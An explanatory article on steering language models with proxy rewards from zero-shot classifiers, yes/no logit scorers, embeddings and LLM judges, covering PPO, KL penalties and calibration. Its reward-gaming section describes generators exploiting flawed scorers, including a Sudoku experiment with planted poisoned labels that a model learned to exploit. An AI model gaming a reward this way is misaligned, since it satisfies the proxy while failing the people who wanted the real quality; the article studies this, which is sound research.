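# Zero-shot classifiers and language-model likelihood as proxy rewards for controllable text generation, and how they fail

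## What is a proxy reward, and why is one used to steer a language model?

Controllable text generation means making a language model produce text with a chosen property, called an attribute, such as a positive tone, a particular topic or the absence of insults. In one common method, an automatic scorer rates the model's output for the attribute, and a training or selection procedure then favours high-scoring outputs. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what the developer actually wants, which is usually text that a human reader would find readable and agree has the attribute.

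In one standard exercise, a language model has to continue a film review from the website IMDB as positively as possible, even when the opening is scathing. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues made this one of six benchmark tasks in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (2022). They used the 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. To score its continuations for positivity from 0 to 1, they trained DistilBERT, a small neural network, on reviews with sentiment labels. Before any steering, the continuations averaged 0.489.

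### How the model writes and how the classifier scores

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries for GPT-2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. After "The acting was", for example, the model might give "wooden" a probability of 0.05 and "superb" 0.03, so either word could come next.

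The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Such products shrink fast, so researchers work with their logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.025 and a log-probability of about −3.7. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, dropping the minus sign and exponentiating gives the perplexity, which is about 3.4 in this example and is lower for more predictable text.

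A classifier scores existing text. Given a review $x$, it assigns a probability to each label. The probability for the attribute $a$ = "positive", written $p(a \mid x)$, is the attribute score. In the film-review task, this score is also the reward, the number that training is meant to increase.

Reinforcement learning trains the language model as a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next actions. Here, an action is the choice of a token. The policy generates a batch of continuations, the classifier scores each one, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring continuations more probable. The algorithm needs only the score from the classifier. This matters because the score is available only once the text is complete, and because sampling tokens at random prevents the usual gradient-based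 training, which uses calculus to trace an error back through every step that led to it.

With PPO, Ramamurthy and colleagues raised average positivity from 0.489 to 0.605, while ordinary training on example reviews reached 0.539. When they retrained the classifier on a tenth of its labels and used that weaker version as the reward, positivity still reached 0.598. Much of the appeal of a reward is that labeling a review as positive or negative takes less work than writing a good positive review, and in this experiment the reward learned from labels also raised positivity more than training on example reviews did.

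### KL divergence

Nothing in a positivity score keeps the text sensible. Developers therefore usually deduct a penalty that grows as the steered model moves away from the base model, the language model as it was before steering. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: take the texts that the steered model produces, and ask how much more probable each is under the steered model than under the base model, as a logarithm. The average of these values is the divergence. For a steered distribution $P$ and a base distribution $Q$,

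$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The formula applies equally to whole texts and to the choice of the next token. Suppose that only "great" and "dull" can follow "The film was", that the base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the steered model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If steering pushes "great" to 0.99, the divergence rises to 0.64. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric: with $P$ and $Q$ swapped, the 0.19 becomes 0.22. (The log-ratio in the penalty that Ramamurthy and colleagues print is upside down. Taken literally it would reward drift, so the definition here is the standard one.)

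In the film-review task, PPO without the penalty raised average positivity to 0.859, compared with 0.605 with the penalty. Perplexity rose to 37.6, compared with 33.5 with the penalty and 32.2 for the untouched model.

### Why not ask people?

When the goal is to produce text that people would judge favourably, the obvious reward is a human rating of each response, but it is difficult to collect enough ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example with 100,000 batches of 512 prompts and eight responses to each prompt, which would require about 400 million ratings. That is a long run, but one a hundred times shorter would still require about four million.

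Prices from a related task give a rough idea of what ratings cost. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers to label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants and had the language model GPT-5.2 label them too. A human label cost 8.3 cents and a machine label about a tenth of a cent. At those rates, 400 million ratings would cost roughly $33 million from people and $400,000 from the model. A small classifier running on the developer's own hardware should cost even less.

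A model can rate text around the clock and, more importantly, a developer can run many copies of it at once. Its speed advantage on a single item is less clear. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models work out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Its human annotators needed one to two hours per 100 examples, or around a minute each, and a large language model can also take seconds to minutes per item. At the human pace, 400 million ratings would take four to eight million hours.

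The developer also cannot collect the ratings beforehand, because the texts that need scoring do not exist until the model writes them, and it writes different ones after each update. A human rater would have to score texts throughout training, leaving expensive hardware idle during the scoring. The usual compromise is to have people label a limited set of texts once, then train a model on those labels to predict how they would have labeled any others.

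The human ratings are themselves noisy, at least for attributes as contested as hostility. Hakimi and colleagues measured agreement between their crowdworkers at 0.43 to 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An independent expert matched the majority vote on 88% of a sample. The researchers still used human labels as the standard for testing their classifiers.

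### From one classifier per attribute to a written description

Classifier-guided generation of this kind goes back to about 2017. In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) gave each attribute its own discriminator, a classifier that evaluates the generator's output. Each discriminator could learn from its own data, so they could use one set of sentences labelled for sentiment and another labelled for tense, without needing any labelled for both. They replaced each sampled token with the probabilities of all possible tokens, which let gradients reach the generator without reinforcement learning. These probabilities became increasingly concentrated on a single token as training went on.

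*Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) tackled style transfer, the rewriting of a sentence in another style with its content intact, without any pairs of matching sentences to learn from. Without pairs, a model has no correct answer to imitate, so scoring its output becomes an attractive alternative. By 2019 researchers in style transfer were using classifier outputs directly as rewards. In *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019), the style reward is the probability that a fixed classifier assigns to the target style. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) adds a score for preserved meaning and a fluency score, the log-probability of the sentence divided by its length. With a classifier trained only once, maximising the style reward was not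 enough to bring that system's sentences into the target style, so the researchers had to keep retraining the classifier on the generator's own output.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the approach over to a large pre-trained model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with reinforcement learning against learned scores, for positive sentiment among other things, and adjusted the weight of the KL penalty as training went on. A few months later Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left GPT-2's parameters alone and used a small classifier to nudge its internal state at each token. Their starting point was a form of Bayes' rule:

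$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

A text is a good example of positive writing to the extent that it is probable as text and the classifier rates it positive. The formula explains why so many systems use a fluency score alongside the attribute score. Dathathri and colleagues warn that steering by the classifier alone soon leads to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples".

All of these scorers needed a separate labelled dataset for each attribute, and some of those datasets were very large. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained one reward model on two million annotated comments to steer away from toxicity and another on millions of product and film reviews to steer sentiment.

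A general model that follows written instructions removes that step. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, prompted GPT-3 with a description or a few examples of the behaviour they wanted and converted its answer into a reward of 0 or 1. They tested this on simple games and negotiation, not on free text. Gallego (2023), in *ZYN*, computed the reward for film reviews from a model's answer to the question "Is this movie review positive?" A model used this way is a zero-shot classifier, which scores text from a written description, with no labelled examples of the attribute. The average positivity of GPT-2's reviews rose from 0.59 to 0.99, as measured by a separate classifier trained on labels. This figure covers only sentiment, and Gallego had also asked a second question about repetitiveness to keep the output from degenerating.

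Later work expanded the written description into a marking scheme. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write video scripts, using a larger language model as judge. The judge awarded points on several written criteria, and the reward was the share of available points that a script earned. Training with fixed criteria raised the average quality score, as rated by a different model, from 63.7 to about 72 out of 100. Replacing each criterion once every script had full marks on it brought the score to 75.8.

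However, a plausible description does not guarantee a usable scorer. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to make fewer false claims and at one stage used a language model's verdicts as the reward. The trained model made more false claims, which the researchers attributed to the judging model's poor ability to tell good corrections from bad ones.

### Reward gaming

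Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, is what happens when the proxy reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Skalse and colleagues (2022) gave a precise condition for when a proxy leaves room for this, and Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, restate it. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

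$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In an invented example, two policies write film reviews. Policy A writes varied and mostly warm reviews, while policy B writes "wonderful, wonderful, a wonderful film" over and over. The true reward is the share of reviews that human readers accept as both positive and readable. The proxy ranks policy B above policy A, which is the opposite of their order under the true reward.

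| | Proxy reward (classifier) | True reward (readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Policy B | 0.95 | 0.10 |

A training procedure that has access only to the classifier's column will move from A towards B.

The condition requires only that two such policies exist. Training may never move from one to the other, for instance because a KL penalty keeps the model close to where it started. But Skalse and colleagues also found that, apart from trivial cases, every pair of reward functions has this problem. No guarantee is therefore possible in general, and how often training finds the bad policy is an empirical question.

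Pang and colleagues built a task where they could check the true reward exactly. They wrote Sudoku grids as strings of digits and trained a small model to complete them. The proxy reward was a classifier's probability that the finished grid was valid. They planted 500 invalid grids labelled "valid", all ending in 7, among the million grids in the classifier's training data. The classifier was right on 99.3% of the test grids, but it accepted all of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. The model began exploiting this error soon after reinforcement learning started. The average reward climbed above 0.8 and around 85% of the model's grids ended in 7, while fewer than 15% were valid. When a model was trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the planted ones, 74.7% of its grids were valid.

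The same failure occurred in a second version where all the labels were correct, but nearly every invalid grid in the training data happened to repeat a digit among its last nine. The classifier scored 99.9% on its test set. The generator learned to avoid that repetition and received an average reward of 0.98 on grids that were wrong for other reasons. In both versions, the test set came from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, but the generator produced grids from a different distribution once it was optimizing the reward.

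## How does a zero-shot classifier turn a written description into a reward?

A zero-shot classifier turns a description such as "a positive film review" into a reward by scoring how well a text fits it. The classifier has no labelled examples of the attribute, so it relies on what it learned from another task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions or matching search queries to documents. That task determines the formula for the score and, to a large extent, which errors a generator can exploit.

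### Entailment

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one passage, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is playing an instrument", but it does not entail "The man is famous". Researchers had built large datasets of such pairs by the late 2010s, and Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, used them to make a classifier for arbitrary labels. The text serves as the premise. A template turns the label into a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports", "this text expresses anger" or "the people there need shelter". The attribute score is the probability of entailment:

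$$s(x,a)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{ent}}(x,h_a)}}{e^{z_{\text{ent}}(x,h_a)}+e^{z_{\text{not}}(x,h_a)}}$$

Here $h_a$ is the hypothesis written for attribute $a$, and the two $z$ terms are the model's logits for "entailment" and "not entailment". Some later models have separate outputs for neutral and contradictory pairs, which adds a third term to the denominator.

Yin and colleagues trained three copies of BERT, a small language model from Google, on three different entailment datasets and combined their predictions. The combination chose the right topic for 45.7% of questions from Yahoo's forum, compared with 10% for always guessing the same one of the ten topics. A classifier trained on Wikipedia articles and their categories did better on topics (52.1%) but worse at identifying emotions and the needs of people in a disaster. Emotions were hard for every method. For example, the correct label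 for the test text "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work" is fear, although no word in the text is close in meaning to "fear".

The wording of the hypothesis strongly affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced each topic name with its dictionary definition, such as "sports" with "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition", accuracy fell from 48.4% to 26.0%. In a reward, the hypothesis is the developer's entire specification, so two descriptions that a person would treat as equivalent can produce quite different rewards.

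### "Yes" against "No"

With a model that can answer questions, the developer can put the attribute into a question instead of a hypothesis. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) gives the example of the line "I'm going to hunt you down!", followed by the question "Does the above text contain a threat?" The model does not have to write an answer. The score comes from the probabilities it assigns to two possible next words:

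$$s(x,q)=\frac{p(\text{Yes}\mid x,q)}{p(\text{Yes}\mid x,q)+p(\text{No}\mid x,q)}$$

Dividing by the sum removes the effect of probability that went to other words, such as "Maybe". Both probabilities come from the same softmax, so its denominator cancels and the logits can take their place. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}$ then gives

$$s(x,q)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{No}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}})}}$$

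The right-hand side is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. *MIPR* (2026), a benchmark for product search, uses both forms for its scorers. The difference form saves memory because the software can skip the logits for the rest of the vocabulary.

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. If "Yes" has a logit of 4 and "No" has a logit of 1, the gap is 3 and the score is 0.95. If the logits are 9 and 8, the gap is 1 and the score is 0.73. A reward equal to the "Yes" logit alone would rise from 4 to 9, even though "Yes" has become less likely relative to "No".

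### ZYN

Gallego ran into this problem while developing ZYN, the 2023 method. The scorer, or critic, was Flan-T5-large, a Google model trained to follow instructions. It received the generated text, then the question "Is this movie review positive?", then the word "Response:". Preliminary experiments used the raw "Yes" logit as the reward, and training collapsed early. Optimising for "Yes" also raised the logits of related tokens such as "No", and the critic's guidance was lost. This is possibly because some texts make any short answer more likely, and such texts are easier to write than a positive review. Rewarding "Yes" relative to "No" removes the benefit of writing them.

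The raw logit also did badly in an experiment with no training. Gallego had a seven-billion-parameter model write 500 film reviews of varying sentiment and theme, then used the same model as a critic to sort them. When the sentiment score used only the "Yes" logit, the texts ranked most negative included refusals, one of which begins "I am sorry, but I am unable to generate a negative review". The refusals presumably got a low "Yes" logit because they are not positive reviews either. A version that contrasted "Yes" with "No" found scathing reviews. It also averaged eight questions instead of using one, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the contrast.

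Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the scale of rewards, and for the film reviews ZYN stretches the probability $s$ and centres it on zero:

$$r=k_s\,(s-k_c),\qquad k_s=10,\; k_c=0.5$$

The reward then runs from −5 to 5. An alternative in the same paper is the log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which equals $z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}$. When $s$ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the stretched probability gains only 0.4 on its ten-point range, while the log-odds rise from 2.9 to 4.6 and have no upper limit. A generator trained on log-odds therefore keeps getting more reward for more emphatic text even after the critic is nearly certain.

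ZYN can also average several questions:

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, f(x,q_i),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

In the film-review runs, the repetitiveness question was "Is this text too repetitive?", and "No" earned the reward instead of "Yes". It had the same weight as the sentiment question. It partly serves the purpose of a fluency score in other systems, although it relies on the same critic as the sentiment question.

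The generators were GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, and a GPT-2 already fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. Each continued 64 real reviews from their first two words. On the separate sentiment classifier, GPT-Neo's average positivity rose from 0.61 to 0.99, almost the same gain as GPT-2's. For GPT-2, the critic's probability of "positive" rose from 0.51 to 0.97, but its average over both questions rose only from 0.53 to 0.82. With equal weights, the score for not being repetitive must have risen from about 0.55 to about 0.67, so it was still far from its maximum when the sentiment score was nearly at its maximum.

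Sentiment is an easy case because good classifiers for it already exist. Gallego also tried three attributes with no labelled data. The average score rose from 0.22 to 0.53 for "Does this movie review focus on boring characters?", from 0.42 to 0.60 for a question about an amazing and thrilling plot, and from 0.58 to 0.80 for one about sounding professional. To check these scores, a larger model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated how well each review fitted its question. Spearman's correlation, which measures from −1 to 1 how similarly the two models ranked the reviews, was 0.69 for boring characters, 0.68 for the plot and 0.53 for sounding professional. These correlations are moderate to fairly strong, but they measure agreement between two language models. Gallego mentions a human evaluation of some samples from each experiment but gives no figures.

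The printed samples suggest that hostility raised the critic's score for boring characters and enthusiasm raised its score for sounding professional. A review that scored 0.75 for boring characters calls the acting "awful" and the script "ill-conceived", but doesn't complain about dull characters. Another scored 0.96 for sounding professional and contains the sentence "The film has quite a deal of skill development". Two samples cannot show how often this happened, but they do show how a trait that merely tends to accompany the attribute can raise the score.

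In the detoxification runs the question was "Does this text contain toxic speech?", with the reward on "No". GPT-Neo's average score rose from 0.27 to 0.50, and that of the smaller Pythia-410M from 0.29 to 0.74. Two hate-speech classifiers trained on labels registered much smaller changes:

| Generator | Critic's reward score | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.27 → 0.50 | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.03 |
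| Pythia-410M | 0.29 → 0.74 | 0.13 → 0.02 | 0.07 → 0.02 |

The mismatch is partly because scores that start near 0.1 cannot fall far, and Pythia's drop was large in relative terms. It is harder to explain why, before any training, the critic gave the average text a probability of around 0.7 of being toxic, while neither trained classifier flagged more than 11% of the texts as hate speech. "Toxic" is a broader term than "hate speech", but probably not broad enough to account for that gap. Much of the rise in reward must have come from changes to text that was never hateful.

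The same question can also serve two opposite aims. Gallego used "Is the AI against guns?" to train a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, once to maximise the score and once, with the sign flipped, to minimise it. The average probability of being against guns started at 0.39, rising to 0.72 in the first case and falling to 0.14 in the second. The paper reports only the critic's own scores for this experiment.

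ZYN takes little compute for a method that uses a language model as the scorer, because each question needs only one pass through the critic and no text generation. A more recent method, RLME (2026), also trains on the probability of "Yes". Both need the critic's token probabilities, which commercial services do not always provide, so Gallego had to ask GPT-3.5-turbo for plain ratings instead.

### Embedding similarity

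An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vector of the text, $f(x)$, and the vector of the description, $f(d_a)$:

$$s(x,a)=\frac{f(x)\cdot f(d_a)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(d_a)\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Real vectors have many more entries. The smallest model released with *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) produces 1,024 numbers per text. It is trained on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a search query and a relevant document. Training raises the cosine similarity of these pairs relative to that of mismatched ones.

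The software encodes the description once and can then compare it with any number of texts, so scoring is very fast. However, the model computes each text's vector without access to the description, so it cannot look for evidence of a particular attribute. A raw similarity also mixes the attribute with everything else the description mentions. For example, "a positive film review" is close to almost any film review, including a hostile one. The usual remedy is to compare the text's similarity to several descriptions, such as "positive" and "negative", and convert the results into probabilities with a softmax.

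Descriptions of what a text should lack are awkward in this scheme. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, 2026) wrote rules for telling similar labels apart but kept them out of the label vectors, because they thought such rules often state what a label excludes and so represent it poorly. They did not test this design decision. If they are right, a developer who wants text free of insults would do better to penalise similarity to "an insulting text" than to reward similarity to "a text without insults".

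There is less evidence for embedding similarity as a reward than for yes-or-no questions. In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-2 to write stories that fitted a description, using similarities from an encoder called CARP as the reward. Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) had trained CARP on stories paired with critiques in *Cut the CARP*. The generator sometimes exploited the reward until its output collapsed, and sometimes learned nothing.

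### A rating from an LLM judge

The remaining option is to prompt a language model with a written criterion and have it score the text. A single score is a coarse reward. *InstUPR* (2024), a method for ranking search results, reports that scores from 1 to 5 produced many ties and that the model often gave most passages a 3. When every text in a batch has the same reward, reinforcement learning has no basis for favoring one text over another.

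If the judge's token probabilities are available, an average over all the possible marks fixes this. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had a model rate texts from 1 to 10 and computed

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x)$$

where $P(i\mid x)$ is the probability of the mark $i$ after the ten probabilities have been scaled to sum to 1. Suppose that the judge gives one text a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Both would most likely get a 7, but their weighted scores are 7.4 and 6.6. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

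Their evidence is stronger than ZYN's in one respect, because they report how people judged the results. Annotators preferred the trained model's summaries over the starting model's 74% of the time, and its replies in helpful dialogue 66% of the time. Another model was trained against a separate reward model, which had learned from the preferences of a judge of the same size, and annotators preferred the first model's summaries over that model's 60% of the time. The judge was no larger than the model being trained, and in the dialogue task it was an exact copy of that model. However, the criterion was overall quality, and a rating for one narrow attribute may behave differently.

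More recent work uses judges that reason before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge can rate one response, compare two or rank a list, with or without a correct answer for reference. Its verdict replaces the classifier's score, and the usual KL penalty still applies. The researchers first train the judge with reinforcement learning rather than using an off-the-shelf model.

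### How accurate are these scorers?

Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, put most of these approaches through the same test in March 2026, with 38 models and 22 English datasets covering sentiment, topic, emotion and intent (what a user is trying to do). The main measure is macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of texts given the label that deserve it, and recall is the share of deserving texts that receive it. F1 combines them as

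$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over labels, however rare each one is. Suppose that 10 of 100 comments are insults and a classifier marks all 100 as harmless. Its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for "harmless" and 0 for "insult", so its macro F1 is only 0.47.

The table gives the best model of each type.

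| Type of scorer | Best model | Sentiment | Topic | Intent | Emotion | Average over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Embedding similarity | GTE-large | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Instruction-tuned language model | Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

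Entailment models have levelled off. Training on a wider mix of entailment data added about 0.06 F1 over older public models, and using the large version of a model instead of the base version added 0.035, but none scored above 0.60. Embedding models also stopped improving with size, with Qwen3 scoring 0.58 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.59 at eight billion. The language models, which ranged from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, gained the most from scale, but models of similar size could differ widely. Qwen3-4B scored 0.65, while two other models of three to four billion parameters scored only 0.43.

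The winning reranker is a yes-or-no scorer with additional training in judging relevance. Search engines use rerankers to reorder documents by relevance to a query, and Aarab used the text as the query and the label descriptions as the documents. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on labelled query-document pairs to give a high probability to "yes" for relevant pairs and to "no" for the others. (Their printed scoring formula exponentiates the two probabilities when it should exponentiate the logits, which, taken literally, would confine every score to between 0.27 and 0.73. *MIPR* gives the logit version for the official code of a related model.) Qwen3-8B, a general language model of the same size, scored 0.66, but it had to pick from a numbered list of labels instead of answering yes-or-no questions. Relevance training therefore seems to prepare a model well for this kind of scoring,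 provided that none of the models had trained on the benchmark's public datasets. Aarab left out models that openly list those datasets as training targets but could not rule out undocumented overlap.

A zero-shot classifier can do well on a benchmark and still provide a poor reward, because the benchmark compares scores for different descriptions of the same text, while reinforcement learning compares scores for different texts against the same description. If a classifier raised every description's score by the same amount when a text was long, its benchmark result would not change, but a generator trained on those scores would learn to write long texts.

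Larger models do considerably better on at least one of the datasets, BANKING77, which consists of customer messages to a bank sorted into 77 kinds of request. Wu and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.67 for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 given only the label names. Adding definitions of each label raised the small model's score to 0.72. Adding rules for telling similar labels apart, along with a search step to narrow down the candidates, raised it to 0.77. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote those rules from the list of labels, without labelled examples. Longer descriptions evidently help a modern model, although dictionary definitions did not help BERT in 2019.

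The large model cost $4.11 per thousand messages, and the small one with the rules cost $0.06, plus a one-time $3.40 to write the rules. At those prices, the four million scores needed for a fairly short training run (see the previous section) would cost about $16,000 from the large model and $240 from the small one. A single yes-or-no question should cost less than a choice among 77 labels, but the price ratio explains why developers still tend to use small scorers during training.

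Large models can score lower than a small one fine-tuned on labelled examples. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and Claude Opus 4.6 on two specialised datasets. Claude did best of these when given five labelled examples in the prompt, but it still scored 3.3 to 3.7 points below a fine-tuned model with three billion parameters.

The gap depends heavily on the label. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash sorted descriptions of attacks by type without being given any examples. For bombings and explosions its F1 was 0.95, about the same as the fine-tuned models'. For "Unknown" it was 0.07, while the best fine-tuned model reached 0.65. The fine-tuned models had learned from the human coders' decisions which cases they put under "Unknown", and the word itself gives almost no information about that.

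## Does the classifier's probability say how strongly the attribute is present?

A score of 0.9 for "positive" is at best an estimate of the chance that a reader would call the review positive, not a measure of how positive the review is. Zero-shot scores are often inaccurate even as estimates of that chance. This matters when the score is used as a reward, because training raises the score regardless of what it measures.

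### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 have the attribute. To check this, an evaluator sorts labelled texts into bins by score. In each bin $i$, the evaluator compares the average score $\bar{s}_i$ with the share of texts that have the attribute, $\bar{y}_i$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of texts $n_i$ in each bin out of $N$ in total:

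$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_i-\bar{s}_i\rvert$$

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 film reviews.

| Score | Reviews | Average score | Share positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Above 0.75 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15, or about 0.09. Roughly two thirds of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident.

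A low ECE does not make a score useful as a reward. In this example 42.7% of the reviews are positive, so a classifier that gave every review 0.427 would have an ECE of zero, but a generator could learn nothing from it. Conversely, halving all the scores would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking of the reviews unchanged.

Language models used as judges are often badly calibrated. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on picking the correct response from pairs in which the other response was subtly wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo, and most of the models were overconfident. Yes-or-no scorers use token probabilities instead, but for GPT-4o these had a higher ECE (0.45) than its stated confidence (0.39). The test used hard questions of knowledge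 and reasoning, so the errors may be smaller for an attribute like sentiment.

Calibration also depends on the texts. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked 13 models for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from arithmetic to summarisation. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Eight small models averaged 0.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model they tested, scored 0.23.

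One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a constant $T$ and converts the result back into a probability. With $T=2$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Afrin and Shihab chose $T$ using 16 labelled examples from the target task, and the scaling cut the small models' average ECE from 0.39 to 0.25. When they fitted a similar correction on a different task, it worsened the Brier score in about a third of cases.

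### Probability, intensity and confidence

A good classifier should score "a pleasant enough way to spend an evening" close to 1, even though the praise is mild, because nearly every reader would agree that it is positive. It should give "A masterpiece, if you enjoy watching paint dry" a low score, despite the much stronger word. Still, probability and intensity tend to rise together, because more praise makes it clearer that a text is positive. A generator that maximises the probability is therefore likely to drift towards gushing reviews, even if the developer wanted only favourable ones.

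Confidence differs from both the attribute's probability and its strength. Tian and colleagues define it, for token probabilities, as the larger of the two answers' probabilities, so a review with a 0.02 probability of being positive and one with a 0.98 probability both get a confidence of 0.98. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the review may be evenly mixed or the classifier may be unable to classify it reliably.

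A developer who cares about intensity needs a scorer that measures it, such as a judge that rates texts on a scale. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper on training models with feedback from other models, researchers trained a model to predict crowdworkers' ratings, from 0 to 4, of how successfully they had got a model to say something harmful. The paper warns, however, that different workers may use the scale differently.

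### Wording and label words

Like the entailment classifier in the previous section, prompted language models are sensitive to wording. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using fifteen prompts. The largest version averaged 72.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across prompts, on a task where guessing gets 50%.

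*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) tested six models on three tasks and found that prompts with minimal instructions accounted for much of this variation. Label names also matter. In *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026), training a classifier with several names for each label helped it handle unfamiliar words as labels, but not abbreviations or codes.

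An easy defence is to average over several wordings. Matiana and colleagues paraphrased each of CARP's criteria four ways and averaged the similarities. *Constitutional AI* picked one of 16 written principles at random for each judgement, and reports that this made the reward model notably more robust than using a single principle.

Language models also give some answer words a higher probability regardless of the question. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open-weight models on questions with equal numbers of correct "Yes" and "No" answers and found that the models leaned moderately towards "No". On one reading-comprehension test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions, and the version trained to follow instructions did so for 63%.

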